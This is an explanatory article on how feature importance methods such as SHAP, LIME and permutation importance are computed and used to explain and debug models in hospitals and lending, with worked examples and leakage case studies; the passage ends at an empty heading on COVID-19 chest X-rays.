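# Using feature importance to debug models and explain their decisions in healthcare and finance

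## What is a feature importance ranking, and how is it computed?

A feature importance ranking lists the inputs to a predictive model, called features, in order of how much each one contributed to the model's output. A feature might be a patient's age or a borrower's debt-to-income ratio. Each feature gets a number, called its attribution, and features are ranked by the size of that number. Hospitals and lenders use these rankings because many of their models add up the results of hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, which is too much arithmetic for a person to follow.

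A credit refusal shows what one looks like. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe a refused applicant from a simulated population of borrowers. The applicant has an account at least 90 days past due and has drawn 53% of a revolving credit limit of $30,809. Sudjianto and Burakov compare the applicant's score with the scores of 50 applicants who only just passed. The gap is 1.76 on the log-odds scale (the natural logarithm of the odds of default), which means that the model puts the applicant's odds of default at nearly six times theirs. They then divide the gap among groups of related features:

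| Group of features | Contribution to the gap (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Past delinquency | +1.87 |
| Age of the credit file | +0.40 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 |
| Instalment debt | −0.13 |
| Public records | −0.13 |
| Recent credit seeking | −0.18 |
| Total | +1.76 |

Delinquency alone contributes more than the whole gap, because four of the other groups count in the applicant's favour and offset part of it.

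The hospital case comes from Xia, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Development and multi-database validation of machine learning models for 28-day mortality prediction*. Their model estimates the chance that an intensive-care patient with chronic lung disease and high blood pressure in the lungs will die within 28 days. Every explanation starts from a base value of 23.3%. For one 83-year-old patient, the model's estimate was 69.8%. Ten features raised the estimate. The paper's list of them starts with a base excess of −19 and a blood pH of 7.06, both signs of severe acid build-up, and later includes a heart rate of 128. Two features, a body weight of 110.5 kg and the absence of pneumonia, lowered the estimate.

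Both of these rankings are local, meaning each describes one prediction. A global ranking describes the model across many cases. In the hospital model, acute kidney injury ranks first globally and base excess second. A global ranking is a poor guide to any one person's result. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated loan decision. The experts found the global ranking insufficient because it described the decision process in general, not the applicant's case.

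### Dividing one prediction by hand

The most widely used attributions are based on a rule from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members when they contribute unequally and some work better together. Several researchers later applied the rule to predictive models, treating the features as the team and the prediction as the earnings. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought that work together under the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

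Take a lender's model and an applicant with three features: high utilisation (U), meaning that the applicant has drawn most of the available credit, late payments (L) and low income (I). The average default risk across all applicants is 10%. As the calculation takes in more of this applicant's features, the predicted risk changes:

| Features taken into account | Predicted default risk |
|---|---|
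| None | 10% |
| U | 18% |
| L | 22% |
| I | 14% |
| U and L | 34% |
| U and I | 22% |
| L and I | 26% |
| U, L and I | 40% |

The three features together raise the risk by 30 points, from 10% to 40%. The share due to late payments depends on the order in which the features are added. Adding late payments first raises the risk by 12 points, from 10% to 22%. Adding them last raises it by 18 points, from 22% to 40%. There is no reason to prefer one order, so Shapley's rule averages the change from adding late payments over all possible orders.

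| Order of entry | Points added by L | Points added by U | Points added by I |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, L, I | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| U, I, L | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| L, U, I | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| L, I, U | 12 | 14 | 4 |
| I, U, L | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| I, L, U | 12 | 14 | 4 |
| Average | 14.67 | 10.67 | 4.67 |

The averages sum to 30, apart from rounding. The local ranking for this applicant is therefore late payments, then utilisation, then income.

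The general formula gives the same result without writing out the orders. For a model with n features, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only those features are known. To compute v(S), analysts fill in the unknown features with values from a reference population, and the result depends on which population they choose and how they draw from it. The second bracket is the change in expected output when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. With three features, that share is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two. For late payments,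 the sum is 12/3 + 16/6 + 12/6 + 18/3, or 14.67.

A feature's score doesn't show how much of it comes from combinations with other features. In this example, the three features add 8, 12 and 4 points on their own, for a total of 24. The other 6 points arise only from combinations. Utilisation and late payments together add 4 points beyond their separate effects, and the rule gives each of them 2. All three features together add a further 2 points, which the rule splits equally. Late payments therefore score 14.67, of which 2.67 points depend on the other two features.

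Analysts usually draw such a result as a waterfall plot. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) explains that the first bar starts at the average prediction, each later bar starts where the previous one ended, and the last ends at the prediction for the case. Here the bars would climb from 10% to 24.67%, then to 35.33%, then to 40%.

To justify sharing out the 30 points by this rule, Lundberg and Lee list three properties that a user might want: the attributions add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. They build on earlier results in game theory to show that, among methods that express an explanation as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have all three. The proof takes v as given, however,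 so it does not establish how to treat the unknown features.

### Avoiding the full calculation

Three features required computing eight risks, one for each set of features. Each additional feature doubles the number of sets, because every existing set can appear with or without it. The hospital model's twelve features make 4,096 sets, twenty features make about a million, and thirty make about a billion. Each v(S) is also an average over many filled-in records, so the computer must run the model even more times than there are sets. Practitioners have three ways to avoid running the model this many times.

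The simplest method is to sample. A program adds the features one at a time in random order, filling in the missing ones from a randomly chosen record, and measures how much the output changes with each addition. It repeats this many times and averages the changes. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) notes that the average is unbiased, but its random error can reorder the list from one run to the next.

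KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, computes attributions by regression. It represents each set of features as a row, with a one for each feature that is present and a zero for each that is absent, and finds the attributions whose sums come closest to the model's outputs across all the rows. The explanation must match the base value when no feature is present and the full prediction when all are. KernelSHAP weights the remaining rows by how many features are present. In a model with ten features, a row with one feature present gets 70 times the weight of a row with five.

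The lender's example is small enough to check this. With three features, the six sets between "none" and "all" have equal weight. Late payments add 12 points when they enter first and 18 when they enter last, and the value that best fits both is their average, 15. The same reasoning gives 11 for utilisation and 5 for income. These sum to 31, one more than the constraint allows, so the regression subtracts a third of a point from each. The results, 14.67, 10.67 and 4.67, are exactly the Shapley values. For a model with many features, KernelSHAP runs the regression on a sample of the sets. It estimates all the attributions jointly, and Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer runs of the model than plain sampling for similar accuracy.

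TreeSHAP needs no sampling, but it works only for models built from decision trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presented it as the first method to compute exact Shapley values for such models in polynomial rather than exponential time. A tree model's output is the sum of its trees' outputs, and Shapley values add up in the same way, so the algorithm can process one tree at a time. Within each tree, it works down the branches and tracks the share of feature sets that would reach each leaf, instead of listing the sets one by one.

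The gain in speed is large in practice. One model that Lundberg and colleagues explained uses 6,765 trees and 79 features to predict deaths. For another, which predicts kidney failure, they estimated that a general-purpose method would need almost two days of processor time for basic explanations, and more than three years if it also measured interactions between pairs of features. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) made the calculation faster still, computing the exact values in linear time without using more memory. This speed and the popularity of tree models for tabular data largely explain why SHAP plots are so common in medical and credit papers.

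### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, takes a different route to a local ranking. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the observation that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. LIME fits a simple model to that neighbourhood and reads the importance of each feature from its coefficients. The procedure has five steps:

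1. Choose the case to explain, such as one refused applicant.
2. Create a large number of altered copies by removing or changing some of the applicant's features at random.
3. Run the original model on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real applicant, so that near-identical copies count most.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted copies, allowing it only a handful of features, and rank those features by their coefficients.

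In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME returns "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

The method uses only the original model's outputs, so it works on any model. With 5,000 altered copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. No theory determines how to alter the copies, how fast the weights should shrink, or how many features to allow, so the user has to choose. The linear model may also fit badly if the original model is highly nonlinear even close to the case. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a user can measure the fit on the altered copies and report it as an estimate of the explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it represents what the model does.

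LIME's coefficients need not add up to the prediction either. An ordinary straight-line fit to the eight risks in the lender's example, with equal weights and no constraints, gives late payments 14.5 points, utilisation 10.5 and income 4.5. The order is the same as before, but the line starts at 8.5% and reaches 38%, whereas the model starts at 10% and reaches 40%. Lundberg and Lee showed that KernelSHAP is LIME without the limit on the number of features and with weights chosen to remove this discrepancy.

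### From one case to the whole model

Permutation importance, the older of the two common global measures, shows how much a model's accuracy depends on each column of the data. An analyst first measures the model's error on records that it was not trained on and whose outcomes are known. The analyst then shuffles one column, such as the number of late payments, so that each borrower gets another borrower's value while everything else stays the same, and measures the error again. If the error rises from 12% to 19%, late payments have an importance of 7 percentage points. If the error does not change, the model's accuracy on those records did not depend on that column. Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001 for random forests, which average many decision trees, and *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) extended it to prediction models in general. Shuffling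 can create impossible records, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history, and the model's error on those may mean little.

Mean absolute SHAP measures how much each feature contributes to a model's output, whether or not the output is right. The analyst computes SHAP values for every case, then averages their absolute values for each feature. *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting sepsis risk in ICU patients* reports a typical ranking, with pneumonia at 0.289, use of the drug norepinephrine at 0.189, mechanical ventilation at 0.184, and respiratory rate last at 0.006. Absolute values are necessary because a feature can raise the output in some cases and lower it in others. In that model, the pneumonia feature mostly raised the predicted risk for patients with pneumonia and lowered it for those without, and a plain average would have let the two effects cancel.

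The two measures can rank features differently. If a model relies heavily on a misleading feature, that feature will have a large mean absolute SHAP value, but shuffling it might leave the error unchanged or even reduce it. Computing permutation importance also requires the true outcomes, which a lender may not learn for years, while SHAP values require only the model and its inputs.

An average also hides rare effects. Suppose an abnormal blood test adds 20 points of risk for one patient in a hundred and nothing for the rest. Its mean absolute attribution is 0.2 points, so it ranks below a feature that shifts everyone's risk by half a point. In Lundberg and colleagues' mortality model, many medical tests had small average attributions but very large ones for a few individuals. They recommend plotting a dot for every person instead of a single bar, so that the outliers stay visible.

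### Explaining the model and explaining the world

All of these numbers describe a model, whereas a causal claim describes what would happen to the patient or the borrower if somebody changed a fact about them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field and finds that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference. These associations become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which rarely hold.

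Norepinephrine is the second most important feature in the sepsis model. Doctors give it to raise dangerously low blood pressure, so its appearance in a record marks a patient who is already gravely ill. A model can use that to predict well, but the drug's high rank is not evidence that withholding it would prevent sepsis.

Medical papers easily slip from reporting associations to explaining causes. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their study can establish only associations, yet they explain the top rank of acute kidney injury by a vicious circle of failing lungs, heart and kidneys. The physiology may well be right, but the ranking is no evidence for it, since kidney injury could rank just as high if it merely accompanied whatever was killing the patients. *An interpretable machine learning model using routine clinical indicators*, on sepsis in children, states more carefully that the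 SHAP patterns "describe associations within the fitted" model.

The distinction is easy to see in the simulated credit refusal because Sudjianto and Burakov wrote the rule that generates the defaults. The applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old, but the age of the file still counts against the applicant by 0.40, because the invented rule makes newer files safer when utilisation is high. Sudjianto and Burakov warn against taking this as evidence that a long credit history is generally a bad sign. With real data, nobody has such a rule to check the explanation against. Fisher and colleagues also point out that a feature one accurate model relies on may be unimportant to another model that predicts the same outcome well.

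An attribution is also a poor guide to action. In the worked example, utilisation contributes 10.67 points, but this doesn't show that paying down the debt would cut the applicant's predicted risk from 40% to about 29%. None of the eight risks is for an applicant with late payments, low income and low utilisation. The 26% for late payments and low income is an average over applicants whose utilisation is unknown, some of them heavily in debt. To find the effect of paying down the debt, someone has to change the utilisation figure and run the model again.

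Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this point in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Raising a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and changing a feature with zero attribution may still change it. For SHAP and similar methods, applied to classes of model as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule for predicting the direction of the change from the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Such a guarantee would have to hold for every model in the class, so attributions may still be informative about many particular models, and the theorem does not apply to simple linear ones. The result holds partly because these methods compare the case with a reference, so an attribution mixes the model's behaviour near the case with its behaviour far away.

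In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) used public credit data to test how often this matters to borrowers. They trained models, listed the top four features for each refused applicant and checked whether changing any one of the four, within realistic limits, could reverse the refusal. For a logistic regression on home-equity loan data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no such feature. These percentages are high partly because most of the refused applicants could not have gained approval by changing just one feature. For 22.2%, no possible change would have led to approval, and another 36.8% would have had to change two or more features at once. A perfect list could have helped the remaining 41.0%. The SHAP lists included a useful feature for a little over half of those applicants, and the LIME lists for fewer than one in five.

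Even when a feature is useful, the list can mislead if it omits the direction of the change. In a second dataset, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 whom the model would have approved only if that income had been at least 581 lower.

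## Who uses importance rankings in practice, and for what?

Engineers and data scientists are the main users of feature importance rankings. They use the rankings to check that a model relies on sensible inputs before it goes into service. Risk analysts, loan officers and clinicians see rankings less often, and borrowers and patients rarely seem to see them. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with a few dozen people at a time, which are better at showing what people do with rankings than how many people use them.

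### How common are they?

The best figures on uptake come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator. Three-quarters of the firms already used AI, and 81% of those had some method of explaining their models. Feature importance was the most popular method, at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. The two categories overlap, since SHAP values also produce a ranking. More than half of firms used three or more methods. SHAP's popularity fits the fact that gradient-boosted trees, which suit TreeSHAP, accounted for 32% of all AI uses, more than any other type of model.

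These figures count a bank that once ran SHAP on a fraud model the same as a bank that runs it on every loan decision. They also don't show who reads the results. Having a method doesn't guarantee that a firm understands its AI. Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 46% told the Bank that they only partly understood their AI technology, largely because some of it came from outside suppliers. The survey runs every two years, and the Bank planned the next one for 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*.

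For a smaller survey in *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project why they used them. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and between them they had tried 16 techniques. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in their data, 20 wanted to increase trust and 18 wanted to debug or improve a model. Only three mentioned compliance with regulations, but this is weak evidence about banks because 24 of the 34 worked in universities and only six in industry.

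Twenty-one respondents chose machine learning specialists as the audience for the explanations, 17 chose experts in the field where the model would be used, and 10 chose non-experts. Fifteen had found it hard to explain the results to end users. Twenty-six of the 34 thought the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately, but 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

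### What engineers and validators do with a ranking

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest account of how companies use explanations, though it is now several years old. It draws on interviews with roughly thirty people from about twenty organisations. Feature importance was by far the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. The engineers who had built the model were usually the ones who read the explanations. They checked whether the top features made sense and treated a surprising one as a reason to investigate.

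One of the organisations supplied explanations to lenders. Data scientists first trained a credit model to the accuracy they wanted. Before launch, risk analysts reviewed the model's Shapley values to check that it used the same features a person would use for the same task. Loan officers and other decision-makers could also see these values, and customer support staff could use them to answer an applicant's questions, for example by saying "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Applicants did not see the values, although the organisation hoped to show them eventually.

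The percentage in that answer is one feature's share of the total size of all the attributions, and it is easy to misread. In the worked example, late payments contributed 14.67 of 30 points, which is 49% of the gap between this applicant and the average one. The applicant, however, would hear that late payments decided 49% of the outcome. A different comparison group could change the percentage even if the model and the decision stayed the same.

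Organisations kept rankings from the people affected for several reasons. The rankings often conflicted with what experts in the field believed, sometimes because the model had learned a spurious feature, which predicts the outcome in the training data but not reliably in use. Some organisations therefore had an expert vet each explanation before anyone else saw it. Three organisations also raised privacy concerns, since an explanation can leak information about the model or its training data.

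Expert review is a flawed test of an importance ranking because, if the model relies on a feature that experts consider irrelevant, they will find a ranking that hides the feature more convincing than a faithful one. Still, 15 of the 34 people in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey judged explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge.

Bhatt and colleagues also drew on interviews with about twenty data scientists who did not yet use explanations, about what they wanted from them. Most struggled to understand why a model performed badly on certain inputs. One wondered whether 5 features might work as well as 60. One organisation could already measure drift, which is a change in a feature's values after launch, but wanted to know which of the drifting features mattered most to the model. A ranking can help by showing which of those features to check first.

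Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and sorted the people involved with a model into three roles. Builders design, train and test the model. Breakers look for problems with it, and include auditors, product managers and experts such as physicians or business analysts. Consumers, such as doctors and bank representatives, use its output to make decisions. One person can have more than one role.

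Builders in this study ranked features to check whether a model was plausible, then shared the ranking with the breakers. One consultant found that the top-ranked features were usually banal, and that new ideas, including things the business could influence, began to appear around fifth or sixth place.

Rankings and plots also helped model builders win over colleagues. A data scientist in banking described giving plots to the compliance and fair-lending teams so that those teams could explain the work to their own superiors. As the teams came to trust the work, they allowed more freedom in the choice of model and required less monitoring. This may be reasonable if the teams used the plots to question the model, but if the plots only reassured them, they reduced their scrutiny without good reason.

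Later interviews suggest that practitioners still had trouble explaining models to people outside technical teams. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Data scientists used SHAP and LIME for technical and legal readers but had no standard method for end users. Ten of the 14 described communicating with non-technical people as a challenge. Nearly all the interviewees worked for AI suppliers or in the car industry, and none worked for a bank or a hospital. In the 42 interviews for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), only one practitioner reported using explanations in a live system to increase trust.

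*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) describes financial institutions that are experimenting with language models to turn SHAP values into prose for call-centre staff, relationship managers and compliance officers. Prose is easier to read than a chart, but generating it adds another step at which an explanation can become wrong while still sounding plausible. Evite and colleagues also interviewed 20 finance professionals in 2025 about their priorities. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as non-negotiable, and regarded a system that lacked either as a liability, however transparent it was. Ease of understanding mattered mainly because it affected whether staff would trust and use a system that already met those conditions.

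### Rankings in hospitals

*Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) reports interviews with 26 practitioners in healthcare and policy, 14 of whom were both doctors and researchers. All 26 had used local methods such as LIME and SHAP. But the study selected people who regularly worked with explanations, so this doesn't show that such methods are widespread in medicine.

A hospital in Taiwan has since used SHAP explanations with ordinary staff, for scheduling rather than patient care. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 156 nurses in eight departments for a year. Managers wrote the schedules by hand for the first six months and with an AI system for the next six. The system used a random forest with 18 features to estimate how much work each nurse could take on, and it showed each nurse a SHAP explanation. Accumulated fatigue, years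 of experience and recent overtime ranked highest overall. Every nurse had an hour of training, which included how to read the explanations.

Of the 156 nurses, 82 (52.6%) viewed the explanations regularly, meaning at least once in each scheduling cycle. In a survey, 122 nurses agreed that the explanations had helped them understand their shifts, but Shia and colleagues did not test whether the nurses understood the explanations. At least 40 of those 122 were not regular viewers, so the answers may partly reflect goodwill towards the new system. Nurses who viewed the explanations more often were also more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46), but Shia and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look.

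Managers used the explanations to answer complaints. One manager reported fewer complaints about unfair schedules and described showing the SHAP explanation to anyone who questioned an assignment. But the schedules had also become fairer. Novices made up 27% of the nurses, and their share of night shifts fell from 42% to 27%. The study had no comparison group, so the drop in complaints could be due to the explanations, the fairer schedules, or both.

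Another problem with using SHAP in these disputes is that it explains only the random forest's estimate of a nurse's capacity for work. A separate program builds the schedule, taking account of staffing levels, rest rules, skills and preferences. A nurse might get a Saturday night shift because nobody else with the right skills was available, and a SHAP chart would not show that.

### What each audience needs

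The table sets out what five audiences would need from a ranking, drawing on the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues and Hong and colleagues.

| Audience | Question to answer | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Why does the model fail on these cases? | All the features, across many cases and several versions of the model |
| Validator, such as a risk analyst or auditor | Is the model sound enough to launch? | A global ranking with the direction of each effect, and tests of how small changes to the inputs affect the output |
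| Clinician or loan officer | Should I accept this prediction, and what can I do about it? | A few relevant features of this one case, with their values |
| Patient or applicant | Why did I get this result, and can I change it? | Reasons in plain language, and changes that someone has tested on the model |
| Regulator | Has the firm met its obligations? | A record of the method and its limits, and evidence that the stated reasons match the model |

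One chart rarely serves all of these people, partly because they differ in what they can read. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) contrasts clinicians, who need to inspect the contributions in technical detail, with patients, who need an accessible account that does not alarm them. For example, a base excess of −19 is useful to an intensive-care doctor but meaningless to most patients' families. Evite and colleagues describe finance staff as comfortable with numbers but not specialists in AI, and these staff need an explanation they can put in a file note or use to answer a regulator's question.

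Even a simple chart requires choices that can confuse a reader. State and colleagues used two SHAP charts to explain a single credit refusal. One started from an average score of 0.70 for "good credit" and fell to 0.32 for this applicant. The other started from 0.30 for "bad credit" and rose to 0.68. The charts contain the same information, but a feature that counts against the applicant has a negative value, in blue, on the first and a positive value, in red, on the second. An engineer will see immediately that the charts are equivalent, but an applicant who sees only one needs to know which outcome it describes to interpret the colours.

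The audiences also have different goals. Interviewees from banks told Hong and colleagues that sales representatives were often more curious than customers about why the model had refused a loan, because the representatives wanted to turn the refusal into an approval. Attributions alone don't show how to do that. The applicant may also want to know how to reverse the refusal, and may separately have a legal right to the reasons for it.

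The hardest conflict is over which features to leave out. A data scientist who worked on an intensive-care model told Hong and colleagues that doctors had five things they always looked at. They had no use for a ranking of 200 features, or for a top ten that they could not act on, and it took several discussions to decide which features to display. A short list of familiar, actionable features suits a doctor at the bedside, but it is a poor basis for validating the model. A validator most needs to see features that the model relies on heavily but no doctor would think to look at, such as which scanner took the image, and the short list will leave these out.

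## How can a ranking reveal a fault in a model?

A ranking can reveal a fault when it conflicts with what experts in the field expect. The conflict doesn't prove that the model is faulty, because a surprising ranking may come from an error in the data, a shortcut the model has learned, or a real pattern nobody had noticed. The ranking looks the same in all three cases, so someone has to propose an explanation and test it by changing the data or the model.

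### The procedure

1. Before computing anything, write down the features that ought to matter and the direction in which each should move the prediction. People who see the ranking first can easily think of a reason for whatever is at the top.
2. Compute a global ranking on records that the model did not train on, and plot the direction of each effect as well as its size. Mean absolute SHAP discards the direction.
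3. Compare the result with the list. Look for one feature far above the rest, a feature that should be irrelevant, an expected feature that is missing, and an effect that runs the wrong way. A missing feature often means that a column is mostly blank or in the wrong units, though a collinear feature may simply have taken its place.
4. Inspect local explanations of the model's worst errors, and check whether the same feature pushed many of them in the wrong direction.
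5. Form a hypothesis about how the suspect feature came to predict the outcome.
6. Test the hypothesis. Altering the feature and rerunning the model shows whether this model uses it. Removing the feature and retraining shows how well a model can do without it.
7. Repair the data or the model, then compute the ranking again, because removing one faulty feature can promote another with the same fault.

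### A leak in a lender's data

Suppose a lender trains a model on 20,000 past loans, 2,000 of which ended in default. The analysts export the loan table as it stands today. One column holds a recovery code, which staff enter when the recovery team takes over an account. Staff have entered it for 1,800 of the defaulters and for 100 borrowers who fell far behind but eventually repaid.

Of the 1,900 loans with a code, 95% ended in default, compared with 1.1% of the 18,100 without one. The code is an excellent predictor in this table but useless in practice, because no applicant can be in recovery on a loan they have not yet received. Statisticians call this data leakage, which means that the training data contain information that will not exist when the model makes its prediction.

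Testing the model on held-out loans does not expose the leak, since those loans come from the same table. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. This model scores 0.98, which alone should make a credit analyst suspicious.

The analysts had expected late payments, utilisation and income to rank highest. The table gives the mean absolute SHAP values, in percentage points of default risk, before and after the repair.

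| Feature | With the recovery code | Retrained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery code | 15.2 | – |
| Late payments | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Utilisation | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Income | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| AUC of the model | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The local explanations point to the same column. The worst errors were for the 200 defaulters without a code, whose risk the model underestimated, and the 100 repayers with one, whose risk it greatly overestimated. The missing code lowered the estimate by about 8 points in the first group, and the code raised it by about 80 points in the second.

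The analysts suspect that staff enter the code only after a borrower has stopped paying. They compare dates and find that every code was entered after the loan application. They also blank the column for all 20,000 loans and rerun the model. The average predicted risk drops from 10% to about 1%, even though 10% of these borrowers defaulted. Live applicants would all have a blank code too, so the lender would have approved nearly everyone and expected about a ninth of the defaults that followed.

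Removing the column and retraining brings the AUC down to 0.77. The lender loses nothing, because the model could never have achieved 0.98 on real applicants. A more thorough repair is to rebuild the table using the values each column had on the day of the application. Other columns, such as the current balance or the date of the last payment, could leak the answer in the same way, and they might move to the top of the next ranking once the recovery code is gone.

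### Leaks in clinical data

Diagnosis codes cause the same problem in hospitals. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025) examined models that predict what will happen to a patient during a hospital stay. Some of these models use diagnosis codes from the same stay as inputs, although staff finalise the codes only after discharge. A model that predicts death in hospital may therefore receive a code for brain death. Developers can find this leak without a ranking, because the documentation for MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two widely used databases of hospital records, warns against using the codes in this way.

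In two studies from 2026, a SHAP ranking led researchers to remove suspect features. *Development and External Validation of a Machine Learning Model* describes a model that uses 55 features to classify patients as having mild cognitive impairment or dementia. The highest-ranked feature was an overall score on a dementia rating scale, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.8, followed by the type of cognitive change at 0.46 and a memory rating at 0.25. All but two of the remaining features were below 0.10. Clinicians use these assessments to make the diagnosis, so the model was largely reproducing their diagnosis. The researchers removed every feature that came from the diagnostic assessment, retrained the model and ranked the features again.

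The other study, *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease*, used records from an Indian hospital. A text field labelled RS had unusually high importance because it contained phrases such as "wheeze present", and the researchers excluded it. Whether such a field is a leak depends on when the model will run. A note of wheezing is a fair input after a doctor has examined the child, but it does not exist when the child arrives. Without this field, age, blood oxygen and breathing rate stood out, as doctors would expect. The researchers rightly caution that a plausible ranking cannot rule out other leaks.

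Sometimes the fault is in the outcome label. *SHAP-based interpretable machine learning for Parkinson's disease severity prediction* (2025) reports a model whose severity label overlapped with its inputs because both drew on a standard rating scale for the disease. The researchers built a new label from five other indicators, including walking speed and age over 70, and classed a patient's disease as severe if at least three applied. The new label removes the overlap only if those five indicators are not also inputs to the model.

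### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of an effect in the wrong direction is from the mid-1990s, long before SHAP. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

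Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the researchers took the rule to the project's doctors. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they were less likely to die than the general population. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent home the patients who most needed treatment.

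The team assumed that the neural network had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to correct the pattern, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else in it needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned to treat asthma as protective, but they could see the weight and change it by hand.

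Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, of 14,199 patients, with a readable model that draws a separate risk curve for each feature. The model was slightly more accurate than a random forest (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846). It again linked asthma to lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original researchers had not noticed the last two effects, which Caruana and colleagues suspect are due to early or aggressive treatment. The heart rate curve also exposed a quirk in the records, where the value was zero for 91% of patients and never between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered normal rates as zero.

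Readable models revealed all of these patterns, but a ranking by effect size alone could have hidden the most dangerous one. Doctors expect asthma to matter in pneumonia, so a high rank by mean absolute SHAP value would have looked correct. A plot showing the direction of the effect would have given them a reason to object.

Removing the asthma column might not have been enough either. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining the model changes the curves for correlated features. Wheezing, another input, could have taken over part of asthma's effect.

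Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on the model's purpose. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), the original model is correct for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under existing care. It needs repair before anyone uses it to change that care.

### The priest's visit

In *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*, Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2020) gave a neural network nearly everything in the MIMIC-III charts, without selecting or cleaning the data. The network had 31,913 possible inputs from more than 21,000 intensive-care stays. After 48 hours of data, it predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.85. It learned a weight for each kind of entry, and these weights were used to rank the entries by importance.

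Three kinds of entry were highly indicative of death: instructions about resuscitation, the assignment of consent to a next of kin, and a visit by the priest. Unlike the lender's recovery code, these entries exist before the outcome. But they often reflect a belief among staff or family that the patient is dying, so the model's predictions may give staff information they already have. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, warn that if the pattern of religious visits changed, the predictions could become wrong, and doctors might act too slowly or intervene unnecessarily.

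The evidence for this case is thin. Deasy and colleagues mention the three entries in one sentence of their discussion. They do not report the size of the effects or retrain the model without the entries, so it is unclear how much of its accuracy depended on them. They suggest that a clinician could ignore such entries and consider the next ones on the list. That might make the list more useful, but the ignored entries would still have affected the prediction.

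### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

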